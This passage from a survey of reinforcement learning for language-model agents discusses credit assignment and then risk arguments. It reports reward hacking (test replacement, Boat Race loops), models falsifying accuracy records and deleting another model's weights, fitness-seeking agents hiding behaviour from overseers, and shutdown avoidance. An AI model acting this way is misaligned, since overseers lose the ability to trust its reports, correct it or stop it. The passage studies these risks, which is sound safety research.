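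They also attribute the growing length of responses under GRPO to the way it spreads the advantage. On Countdown, incorrect responses became much longer when training included incorrect answers and stayed about the same length when it didn't. But the cause they identify is GRPO's division by length, which a trainer can remove while keeping the even credit.

### Observations break the first assumption

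Once a tool or a user replies, the history contains text that the model didn't write, so the model's output alone no longer determines the next state. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training (2026)* points out that a known shortcut for inferring rewards from a trained model's probabilities no longer works in this setting.

In the earlier example of a key in one of four files, no single text chosen in advance works as well as reacting to the tool's reply. A definition of bandit problems that counts a whole strategy ("call the tool, then name whichever file it reports") as one arm would also include chess.

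A problem can be sequential even without uncertainty. The taxi example in the first section involves no chance, and the company could treat each of the eight possible shifts as a separate bandit arm. That would work, but it would ignore what the shifts have in common. Two different mornings can both leave the taxi in the centre with two rides to go, and what the company learns about that situation applies to both. But when the state is the complete text so far, two different texts never lead to the same state.

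In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) compared a small network that was given its current position with one that was given only its past moves. Each had to learn ten correct moves in a row in a toy problem where any mistake sent it back to the start. The network given its position learned the sequence within 30,000 steps, while the other still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

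They then trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on three puzzles, giving it either its past actions or the puzzle's current state as input.

| Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past actions | 92.3% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Current state | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The second model didn't have to track the board itself, because a separate system worked out the new state after each move. But many agent environments provide the same help. A coding agent can open a file to see its current contents instead of reconstructing them from earlier edits. Observations can therefore make a long problem easier to learn as well as less predictable.

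Having several turns doesn't guarantee that a problem is sequential, though. *COBALT (2026)* trains models to write a program, see test results and try again, and it reduces this task to a contextual bandit. The argument is that a bad draft does no lasting harm, because the model can still submit the best program on the next turn. For the best possible policy, the advantage of an action is then

$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

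which involves only the reward for the current turn. The trainer can therefore take any history as the context and train the model to write the best next program.

*COBALT* calls this property *one-step recoverability* and defines it by requiring $A^*$ to lie between −1 and 0. That requirement is too weak by itself, because every task meets it if an episode's total reward is between 0 and 1, even a task where the agent can delete the only copy of a database. The equation is stronger because it rules out lasting damage. However, it describes a policy that could write the best program without help from the tests, whereas a real model may learn from a failed draft.

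### Even credit often survives

Many multi-turn systems still use trajectory-level credit, so the second assumption often holds for agents. The four-step derivation doesn't use the first assumption. If we replace the prompt with the history and mask the observations, the same steps show that GRPO trains a software agent to imitate its own successful episodes and avoid its failed ones. A reduction to filtered training therefore can't show that the underlying problem is a bandit, because it also holds when the problem isn't one.

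Giving every action in an episode equal credit can also teach an action whose benefit comes only later. Suppose an agent looking for the key calls the tool in half of its episodes and guesses in the other half. It succeeds in 25% of the episodes where it guesses and 60% of those where it calls the tool. The second figure isn't higher because the agent sometimes ignores the reply. The average score is 0.425, so the tool call receives an average credit of +0.175 and guessing receives −0.175. The agent learns to call the tool first, although the training algorithm never identifies why the call helped.

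The drawback is the noise from all the other turns, which grows with the length of the episode. In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found that PPO beat every method without a critic in classic control tasks, except when episodes were short, as in balancing a pole on a cart. Their groups mixed unrelated episodes, which puts GRPO at a disadvantage it doesn't have when all rollouts in a group attempt the same task. For language-model agents, Li and colleagues mention in *Turn-PPO* that two other projects, GEM and ST-PPO, also found turn-level PPO usually better than GRPO, especially on long and complex tasks.

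### Filtered self-imitation against reinforcement learning

If GRPO were only filtered supervised training, a simpler method that fine-tunes on successful samples should do as well. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested this on single responses, asking the model to apply a series of filters and operations to a range of integers and report the result. Both methods used the same 4-billion-parameter starting model, the same training problems (100 or fewer), and the same checker. The simpler method drew 192 samples per problem from the starting model and kept the correct ones. Chaudhry tuned the simpler method's settings in 27 runs but used a single published recipe for GRPO.

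GRPO still beat imitation by 8 to 11 points on new problems. On a set of 73 training problems that the model sometimes solved, GRPO reached 77.8% and imitation 66.9%, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3%. Repeating the imitation in three rounds, each with samples from the latest model, raised its score to 70.1%, which closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO.

This doesn't contradict Samineni and colleagues, whose filtered training samples from the current policy throughout and also learns from failures. Filtered training equals the policy gradient only when the samples come from the current policy, and most of Chaudhry's came from the untrained one. The imitation data also came mainly from easy problems. Even in the version with mixed difficulty, only 595 of 7,961 samples came from hard problems, where GRPO gained most. The remaining 70% of the gap could come from learning from failures,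 fresher samples, a higher learning rate or GRPO's larger number of samples, which Chaudhry didn't test separately.

On multi-turn tasks, developers combine imitation and reinforcement learning more often than they compare them. *T²PO (2026)* fine-tunes an agent on its own high-scoring episodes for one pass before reinforcement learning, to reduce malformed actions. Too much of this fine-tuning weakens the model's reasoning and hinders the later training. *EvolveSearch (2025)* alternates between the two methods. It fine-tunes on high-reward rollouts from the reinforcement-learning phase, favoring those with many tool calls, to get a better starting point for the next phase. Neither design shows how well imitation would work on its own.

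Two results from earlier sections come closer to a fair test. ArCHer outperformed imitation of the best recent episodes, but it also reused old data, so its critic may not explain all of the improvement. In the long software-engineering project, reinforcement learning still helped after the model had been trained to imitate its own successes, but more rounds of imitation might have helped too. A fair test would train both methods on equally fresh rollouts of the same multi-turn tasks and vary only whether the trainer uses failures and how it assigns credit.

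### Three questions and four cases

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one:

1. Is the problem sequential? It is if actions change later situations, or if replies reveal something the prompt didn't settle.
2. Does the algorithm exploit this? It does if it uses what happens during an episode to judge individual turns, for example with a critic or by comparing rollouts from a shared state.
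3. Does the trained policy act on feedback? It does if a different reply leads it to a suitably different next action.

| Case | Sequential problem? | Does the algorithm exploit it? | Does the policy act on feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response scored by a preference model | No, if the whole response counts as the action | A token-level critic can, but only within the text | No feedback arrives |
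| A long solution to a mathematics problem | Only within the model's own text | Not with GRPO; a critic can judge partial solutions | Only on its own working |
| A calculator call with a fixed answer | Barely: the prompt already determines the result, and nothing else changes | Usually there is little to exploit | It should, and a false result would test this |
| A software agent in a stateful sandbox | Yes: replies reveal hidden facts, and edits last | Depends on the trainer | Often, and better after training |

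The mathematics case is the hardest to classify. An early mistake can ruin the final answer, and a model that notices the mistake can go back. This resembles an agent's recovery, but the evidence of the error comes from the model itself. With unlimited computing power, the model could have worked out the right solution from the prompt alone. The same is true when it uses a calculator. The calculator's reply is text that the policy didn't write, so the first assumption is literally false, but the policy could have computed 17 × 24 without the call. The software agent differs because it can't work out what is in the files from a bug report, however long it thinks.

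The answers can also differ. Zeng and colleagues' search agents faced a sequential problem with two real steps, but the version trained only on outcomes stopped searching, so its policy received no feedback to act on. Conversely, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* found that agents trained with GRPO and equal credit for every turn improved most in states that followed an error. An algorithm that treats all turns alike can therefore produce a policy that responds differently depending on what happened earlier.

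"Bandit" is therefore the wrong description of the software agent's problem and trained behavior, though it often fairly describes how the trainer assigns credit.

### Learning that continues after deployment

Some researchers set a standard that none of these four cases meets. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, expect future agents to operate in continuing streams of experience. They contrast this with today's agents, which have short interactions, carry little information from one to the next, and aim only at results within the current episode.

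Agentic training usually resets the environment between episodes, even when each episode lasts for hours. A coding agent that leaves a clear note for whoever works on the program next earns no reward for it, because the sandbox resets and no later episode benefits. In a continuing stream of tasks, the next task would start from the code as the agent left it, and the note could increase the agent's reward weeks later.

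Sutton also insists that an agent should keep learning during use. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, with Dwarkesh Patel, he describes intelligence as taking a lifelong stream of sensations, actions and rewards and changing the actions to increase the rewards. He objects that a language model won't change when something unexpected happens. This is true of a deployed model's weights, but its behavior can change within an episode. For example, an agent that reads an error message often does something else next. Sutton accepts that a model trained to find proofs has, in a way, been given a goal, but he regards mathematics as closer to planning with known rules. He thinks an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the world from experience.

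Reinforcement learning, as the term is usually used, does not require an agent to keep learning after training ends. AlphaGo learned from separate games and played its best-known matches with fixed weights, and PPO's simulated robots also trained in episodes. Excluding language-model agents because their weights are frozen would also exclude much of the field's best-known work. Whether an agent learns continually is better treated as a fourth question, and for most deployed agents the answer is no.

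Cursor is a partial exception, because it updates its models every few hours on data from real users. Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab with Rich Sutton to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he counts two of Cursor's models as examples of continual learning, but objects that each update pools data from thousands of people, so a user can't teach their own copy something specific. Updating a model on one person's data is difficult because training on a single new example can damage what the model has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Large batches from many users reduce the damage, but one user's data doesn't provide such batches.

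Sutton thinks forgetting can be fixed. He proposes giving each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives, and regularly adding new random units that the network can use. Javed doubts that developers could simply switch an existing language model to these methods, because the network has to learn its learning rates along with everything else. He would train a new model from scratch.

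*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* replies that a system can learn continually even if the language model inside it doesn't. An agent that saves notes and reads them before the next task adapts without changing its weights, as the memory methods for exploration showed. Javed agrees that context can hold part of what an agent learns, but he wants the weights to change as well. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and take two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet.

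## Risk arguments about the reward: gaming it and seeking it

*AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2026) argues that the failures of today's deployed agents are instances of problems that reinforcement-learning research formalized long ago, and that the field's safety research can help diagnose and address them. The paper bases this on the similarity between what these agents do and how reinforcement learning formulates a problem. The agents pursue long-term objectives, their actions have delayed consequences, and they work in a cycle of observation, feedback and action.

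The shared formulation makes those failures possible, but each argument about them depends on further premises. For instance, many deployed agents receive no reward while they work, so an argument about the effects of reward has to be about their training. A developer can also build an agent by giving a chatbot tools and a prompt, without any agentic training. That agent faces the same sequential problem, but no reward has shaped how it uses the tools.

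The risk arguments about reward involve two separate claims. One is that agents will engage in *reward hacking*, getting a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The other is that they will become *reward-seeking*, choosing actions because they expect those actions to score well. An agent that wants a high score but can get one only by doing the task properly is seeking reward without hacking it. An agent can also hack a reward out of habit, without knowing that the reward exists.

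### When the score differs from the goal

Reward hacking requires a score that differs from what the designer wants, and training that pushes the score up. Write $R$ for the score and $R^*$ for the value the designer would really assign to an episode. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R^*] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R - R^*]$$

Training follows the left-hand side. The last term pushes training towards behavior that scores higher than it should, and collecting more rollouts doesn't remove that push. It also occurs in single-response training, where InstructGPT needed a KL penalty to limit it.

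Training over several turns gives an agent more ways to exploit the reward. A single response can get a higher score from a reward model than it deserves, but an agent that works on a computer may also be able to change the test. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of an agent that is rewarded when its code passes unit tests, and that can get the reward by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true". If the environment gives rewards along the way, an agent can also collect the same one repeatedly, such as a turn reward for searching.

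This concern is older than language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described gamed objectives as a generalization of *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several such problems into small games with two scores. The agent trains on one score, the observed reward, and researchers judge it by a hidden score that reflects what they want. A game is a *specification problem* if the two scores differ and a *robustness problem* if they are the same, in which case any failure must have a cause other than a wrong reward.

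### The gridworlds as text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted the nine games for language models. The agent sees a grid of characters, is told that it is the letter A, and chooses one of four moves at each step, for up to 50 steps. The prompt doesn't mention the objective or the reward.

In the game Boat Race, the agent is supposed to drive laps around a small track. The agent receives the observed reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. An agent can therefore collect observed reward without making progress by repeatedly driving onto an arrow and backing off.

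Çağatan and Zhao first tested four models without training them on the games. In one Boat Race episode, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini began moving back and forth between two squares after step 36. It noted this in its reasoning but carried on. The larger reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned a nearly perfect hidden reward of 48.4. A version of the same model without long reasoning earned −9.1, which rose to 22.0 when the prompt told it to complete laps.

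Çağatan and Zhao call the loop specification gaming, but this part of their evidence is weak. The untrained models never saw a reward and could only guess what the arrows meant. Telling the model the goal also removed much of the failure, which suggests that some of it was confusion about the task. Confusion can also make a model look safe. In a game that tests whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the off-switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

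The training experiments are more informative. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Besides Boat Race, they used a specification problem called Absent Supervisor. It has a shortcut across a tile that the designer never wants the agent to cross, but crossing it lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The table shows approximate results for the two larger models.

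| Game | Model size | Observed reward, before → after | Hidden reward, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 |
| Boat Race | 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race | 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |

The first row covers two of three training runs because the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter runs in the table stopped before they fully converged.

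Training opened a gap between the two rewards in every row. In Boat Race, all four model sizes settled into the back-and-forth loop. But the hidden reward also rose in every row, which the paper omits when it concludes that training fails to improve hidden performance. The untrained agents could barely play, so even a flawed reward taught them something useful. The paper also describes the gap in Absent Supervisor as narrower for the largest model, but by its rounded figures the gap is about 15 for both.

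### Why better exploration didn't help

Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration. In their account, the model is competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and GRPO reinforces it before the agent ever tries the safe one. They tested several remedies:

- Comparing actions taken in the same state, with GiGPO, changed nothing in Absent Supervisor.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it.
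- Showing the agent its last 10 steps instead of 2 didn't help there either.
- A small entropy bonus left the exploits in both games in place, and one ten times as large made the output incoherent.

The paper concludes that reward hacking resists standard mitigations. However, these mitigations all help an agent find higher-scoring behavior, and the intended behavior in these games often doesn't score higher. The model that drove nearly perfect laps in Boat Race earned an observed reward of 24, compared with about 22 for the trained agents' loop, so an agent that discovered the laps would have gained little by switching to them. In Absent Supervisor, the longer path earns more reward when the supervisor is present, so exploration could help in those episodes. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut earns more, so even an agent that explored perfectly would take it.

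The same study includes a real exploration failure in a robustness problem called Island Navigation. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and it loses a point with every step. Most of the trained agents learned to walk straight into the water, because drowning early loses fewer points than wandering. In one run, the 14-billion-parameter model discovered that reaching the goal earns far more, about 45 points. Better exploration could fix this failure without any change to the reward, whereas Boat Race needs a reward function that rewards laps.

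These games are tiny, and Çağatan and Zhao leave for later work the question of whether their results transfer to tool-using and coding agents. But the same pattern has occurred in a commercial product, when Cursor's Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because its training never penalized them. Researchers have therefore observed reward hacking in trained agents whose reward had a known flaw. How often it occurs depends on how many such flaws designers leave in, which researchers can't estimate by studying deliberately flawed games.

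### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximize its reward signal, and that such a system will tend towards wireheading as it becomes more intelligent. On this view, a capable agent would exploit a flawed test because it wants the score, and it would also look for flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

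The usual reply is that training an agent on a reward doesn't necessarily make it seek that reward. In PPO and GRPO, the reward acts only through the advantage, which scales the update to the probabilities of actions the agent has already taken. The policy maps a history to action probabilities, and the reward needn't appear in that history. An agent rewarded for fixing bugs learns the habits and reasoning that led to fixes, and these may be about bugs rather than scores.

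Training favors policies that earn high rewards, but those policies need not aim at reward. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it fixes a bug, training favors a policy that aims to fix bugs as strongly as one that aims at reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but many people use contraception.

Convergence theorems don't settle the question either. Some guarantee that a learner will find the best policy for its reward, which would include tampering with the scorer if that earned the most reward. But they generally assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Language-model agents explore far less than that. For example, the groups of 256 rollouts never guessed a three-color passcode.

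The trained Boat Race agents fit the reply well. Their prompts contained the grid and their recent moves but no score, so they couldn't have been responding to a reward they saw. GRPO had just made the loop more likely. This is clearly reward hacking, but it isn't evidence of reward-seeking.

### Agents that plan

The reply is weaker for a system that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest, because it does select actions for their expected reward. Even then, its predictions can differ from the reward it would actually get. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. They act on their learned sense of what is good, even though taking the drug would feel rewarding.

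GRPO gives a language model no component that predicts returns. PPO trains a critic that does, but the critic is normally used only in training, and the agent chooses its actions without it. But a language model can plan in words. It might write that the hidden tests probably cover only three cases, and then handle just those three. The tokens in that reasoning receive the episode's advantage, like any other tokens the model generates.

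Suppose an agent reasons about how its work will be checked in 1% of its episodes and succeeds in 60% of those. In the rest, it reasons only about the task and succeeds 50% of the time. The average success rate is 50.1%, so reasoning about the check receives an average credit of +0.099 and will become more common. If the check were perfect and both kinds of reasoning succeeded equally often, training would favor neither.

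A policy-gradient method can teach an agent to seek reward if the agent sometimes thinks about its score and doing so earns more reward than thinking about the task. A simulated robot that starts with random movements doesn't meet the first condition. A language model can meet it before reinforcement learning begins, because its pretraining text includes a lot of writing about tests, grades and AI training.

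Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Missing Half* how readily some models act on information about their own evaluation. They trained eight models on ordinary programming problems, with system prompts that supplied background information, for example that a file recorded the model's training performance and that the developers might abandon the model if it performed poorly. The reward depended only on whether the program passed its tests, so changing the file did not affect the reward.

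Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took at least one harmful action in 74.4% of training runs when its prompt gave only background information and no hint about what to do. Harmful actions in the study include falsifying recorded accuracy, deleting another model's weights and filling up the disk. The other seven models had rates between 3% and 29%, so the 74.4% rate is an outlier. A run counts even if it contains only one harmful action, so the behavior could be rare within each run.

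Zhang, Lu and colleagues distinguish these actions from reward hacking because the actions don't exploit the reward. For the same reason, the actions aren't evidence that training taught the models to seek reward. The models were responding to a scenario in the prompt. But a model that falsifies its accuracy record when told that poor results have consequences already has concepts about scores that reinforcement learning could build on.

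Agentic training may also meet the second condition more often than single-response training did. Programming, searching and playing games require different skills, but working out how the result will be checked can raise reward in all of them. So can doing what the user asked, which means variety alone doesn't favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking has an advantage on tasks whose checks reward something other than what the user asked for.

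Some critics of Bostrom's claim also argue that there is little reason to expect language models to develop hidden goals of their own. Their argument covers models that are pretrained and then lightly trained on human feedback, and explicitly excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. It therefore gives no reason to expect that the agents discussed here will lack hidden goals. The point about the update rule still applies, because agentic training uses the same algorithms. Training an agent on reward doesn't imply that it wants reward, but what a particular agent has learned to want remains an open question.

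### Rewards written in code

Byrnes expects the old failures to return, but mainly in a future kind of AI. He thinks today's language models are fairly safe because most of their abilities come from imitating human text. He illustrates this with made-up figures for the chance of getting a difficult proof right: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after training with checkable rewards. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of the increase, though he gives 99% in the text. He argues that later training mostly selects among behaviors the model learned from people, which bring human habits and desires with them.

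Byrnes contrasts this with a future "brain-like" AI that would build all its behavior through reinforcement learning. Its desires would come from a reward function written in code, which rewards what it measures even when that differs from what the programmer intended. He applies this argument to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in which Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding an agent with measurements from the world, combined in a way that depends on the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

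An agent rewarded for a user's step count could raise the count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A more powerful agent could force the user to exercise. Silver and Sutton propose letting user feedback adjust how the reward combines its measurements, but Byrnes replies that this doesn't help if every available combination is dangerous to maximize. An agent could also pressure people into giving good feedback.

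Developers currently handle such problems by monitoring the agent, changing the reward and retraining, as Cursor did. Byrnes agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail when an agent can foresee the correction and plan to avoid it, for example by hiding its behavior.

Instead of writing the reward as ordinary code, a developer could use the output of a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behavior, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Byrnes argues that this works in language models because the training is gentle, partly thanks to the KL penalty, but that under strong optimization a policy finds inputs that fool the classifier. A classifier also can't distinguish an agent that behaves well from one that misbehaves only when it won't be caught.

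But when current language models fool a reward model, they tend to produce repetitive nonsense, which is useless rather than dangerous. A commenter on Byrnes's essay develops this into probably the best reply to his argument. If agents keep producing papers that look good but are wrong and programs that pass their tests but don't work, then reward hacking also limits what they can do. Developers would have to solve much of the problem before they could build an agent powerful enough to be a threat.

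Byrnes responds that developers can get capable agents by giving the reward only after they have confirmed the result. For example, someone who tells an AI to earn a billion dollars can withhold the reward until the money is in the bank and they have checked how it got there. The agent would be useful until it could seize control of the reward. He doesn't think the method would work for safety research, because people can't reliably tell whether an argument about safety is correct, however long they wait. The commenter is more optimistic about checking such work, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

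Both sides are arguing about systems that don't exist yet. Agentic training falls between Byrnes's two cases. It starts from a pretrained model, and the evidence that it mainly reweights the model's existing abilities supports his account of where they come from. But many of its rewards are code, such as unit tests and exact-match checks. The protection from gentle training is also weaker than it was for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty in their RAGEN experiments, and Çağatan and Zhao kept a small one and still saw the Boat Race loop. Byrnes writes that concern about language models should grow if training with checkable rewards becomes a larger source of their behavior.

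### Fitness-seeking

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* is about the models this kind of training produces. It defines *fitness-seeking* as a family of motivations centered on doing well in training and evaluation, of which reward-seeking is the best known. A fitness-seeker might also want each of its actions to be reinforced, or want developers to choose it for deployment.

As evidence, Redwood Research reports that current AIs routinely write programs that handle only the known test cases, train models on their test data, and play down problems in their work. It describes this misbehavior as still somewhat incoherent and its own account of the risks as speculative. In the comments on his 2025 essay, Byrnes had expected companies to correct this kind of dishonesty very soon.

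Redwood considers fitness-seekers safer in several ways than an AI that secretly pursues a single long-term goal. Many of them would be easy to satisfy, since a developer can give a high score with little effort. A copy that seeks only a high score on its own task has little reason to protect another copy, and might report it for a reward. Developers are also likely to notice fitness-seeking early, because an agent that seeks reward only in the current episode can't benefit from waiting for a later opportunity. Redwood still sees four ways such agents could contribute to a catastrophe.

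| Risk | How it would happen | Evidence that Redwood offers from existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Potemkin work | Agents do well only where someone can check, so their safety research looks better than it is | Work that exploits easy checks and plays down problems |
| Instability | One copy adopts an ambitious goal during use and spreads it through shared notes or memory | A loose precedent: for a time, the chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as the trait spread |
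| Manipulation | Another person or AI promises agents the reward they want | None |
| Outcome enforcement | Very capable agents take control to make sure of their reward | None |

Of these risks, only Potemkin work resembles something people already observe. Redwood expects it to harm safety research more than capabilities research, where experiments often show whether an idea improved performance. The last risk also depends on an argument about power, which the next section covers.

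Longer episodes could make fitness-seekers more dangerous. An agent with ten turns to fix a function has few ways to increase its score by interfering with anything else, but an agent that runs a research project for months has many more. Redwood Research therefore suggests dividing large projects into small tasks for separate agents, though it expects them to work together less well.

Training agents on real use, as Cursor does, could both increase and reduce risk. The company can penalize bad behavior it notices, but this may teach an agent to misbehave only where nobody looks. If the reward depends on the success of a whole deployment, separate copies of the agent may also start to treat the deployment as one shared task and cooperate in subverting it. On the other hand, a regular reward makes an agent's goals less likely to drift, because its actions have to keep scoring well.

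### Testing for fitness-seeking

The best objection to Redwood Research's account is that the same behavior has simpler explanations, and Redwood itself mentions two for sloppy work. An agent may do badly at tasks that are hard to check because training gave it little useful feedback on them, or because it doesn't try very hard at them. Training may also have directly reinforced the habit of hardcoding test answers, as it reinforced the Boat Race loop, without making the agent seek high scores in general.

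The explanations predict different behavior when the scoring changes. An agent with a reinforced habit should keep acting on it until further training weakens it, while a fitness-seeker should change its behavior as soon as it learns what now earns a high score. Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to need very few examples to adapt, or perhaps only a truthful description of the new reward in the prompt.

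An obedient agent might treat a description of the reward as an instruction, so such a test needs a user request that conflicts with the stated reward. For example, the user could ask for a program that handles every input, while the agent reads in a separate note that the grader will run only three known cases. An agent that usually writes complete programs but covers only those three cases after reading the note would be responding to the score. If it went back to writing complete programs when told that the grader was thorough, old habit would be unlikely to explain its behavior.

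If fitness-seekers respond to accurate descriptions of the reward, developers could also use such descriptions to redirect them towards a better measure without retraining. Redwood Research recommends that developers always describe rewards honestly in at least one trusted part of the prompt, so that agents learn to believe it. It doubts that developers could exploit this trust for long by lying, because agents that learn during deployment would probably find out. Honest descriptions wouldn't remove the underlying motive, however, and would help only as far as developers can measure what they want.

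## Risk arguments about long horizons: power, shutdown and side effects

An agent that fixes one bug and is scored immediately has no use for spare computing credits, but they may help if the work continues for another hundred turns. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals will find the same intermediate steps useful, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. These steps help an agent only if later rewards count, so the argument applies only to sequential problems. The taxi in the first section is a harmless example, since it accepts a lower fare to stay in the centre, where better rides start.

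### A choice between shutdown and three rooms

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of part of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small decision tree shows the idea.

```
Start ─┬─ Shutdown
       └─ Hallway ─┬─ Room A
                   ├─ Room B
                   └─ Room C
```

Once the agent enters a room or shutdown, it stays there. In this model every state, including shutdown, has a fixed reward, which the agent collects on each step it spends there. If only the long-run average reward counts, the agent will head for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign four different reward values to those states. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so going to the hallway is optimal for three quarters of the assignments.

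If only the next step counts (γ = 0), the agent compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for the hallway itself. Each is higher in half of the assignments, so the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears.

The general theorem applies when the long-run outcomes available after one action include a copy of those available after another, where a copy means the same outcomes with some states relabeled. For any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among states make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. A terminal state offers only one long-run outcome, so optimal policies tend to avoid it when several others are available.

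Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest return available from *s* under reward function *R*, and the average is over reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the hallway has a power of 3/4, which is the expected maximum of three draws. This definition of power is much milder than power over people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

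### Which premises hold for trained agents

| Premise | In agentic training |
|---|---|
| Actions affect later states | Yes, if the environment keeps their effects |
| Later rewards count | Yes, but usually only until the episode ends |
| The policy is optimal | No |
| The policy sees the full state | No |
| All reassignments of the rewards count equally | No, developers choose rewards for useful work |

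An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown depends heavily on when the episode ends. If hidden tests score its work, the agent loses all its reward when someone stops it in turn three, but none when they stop it after the tests. Such training therefore gives it a reason to avoid interruption during the task but no reason to keep running afterward. Ordinary task training can even teach agents to finish sooner, as Ye and colleagues found when they asked trained agents to explore.

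A pretrained policy is also far from optimal. It mostly samples actions like those in its training data, and reward can't reinforce disabling a shutdown script if the policy never tries it. But the policy may resist shutdown even without being rewarded for it, since people and fictional machines resist being stopped in plenty of its training text.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that power-seeking tendencies can arise even in decision-makers that aren't optimal, if they are *retargetable*. This roughly means that changing their goal can redirect them to other outcomes. Language models fit this description fairly well, because a different reward or prompt can lead the same model to a different outcome. But the result is still about how many possible goals lead to power-seeking, and developers don't pick goals at random.

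### Goals that fit the training data

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) takes training into account. It assumes that the agent learns some goal, and considers all goals for which the agent's behavior in training would have been optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

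Suppose the agent now meets a shutdown option in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards here, so swapping two of them produces another goal that fits equally well. Take a goal that favors shutdown, and swap shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent could keep visiting. The new goal favors avoiding shutdown. If there are *n* such states, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that don't, so the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least

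$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With three rooms this is again 3/4. In this version the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, and the swap works if the discounted number of visits to a room is greater than one. In the tree that number is γ/(1−γ), so γ must be above 0.5.

Krakovna and Kramar assume, for simplicity, that training picks a goal at random from those that fit, that rewards are never negative, and that no state the agent can reach is similar enough to a training state to count as the same one. These assumptions suit language-model agents poorly. An agent on an unfamiliar machine still sees commands and instructions much like those it trained on. Many agentic rewards also subtract points for extra steps, which can make ending early attractive, as it did for the gridworld agents that walked into the water.

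### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems establish much less than the risk argument needs. His main objection is that they support the wrong premise. Power may be useful for many goals without agents pursuing it, and agents may pursue it without going so far as to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. He also objects that the theorems ignore designers' choices and treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against it.

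Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting final states as a way to predict what an agent will do. The paper replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 27 states, the tree has 30 final states, and the best one is in Dreamland for 90% of assignments. By the earlier reasoning, most agents should then choose Dreamland. Either adding Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that all 27 states are equivalent, in which case counting states was a poor guide to its behavior.

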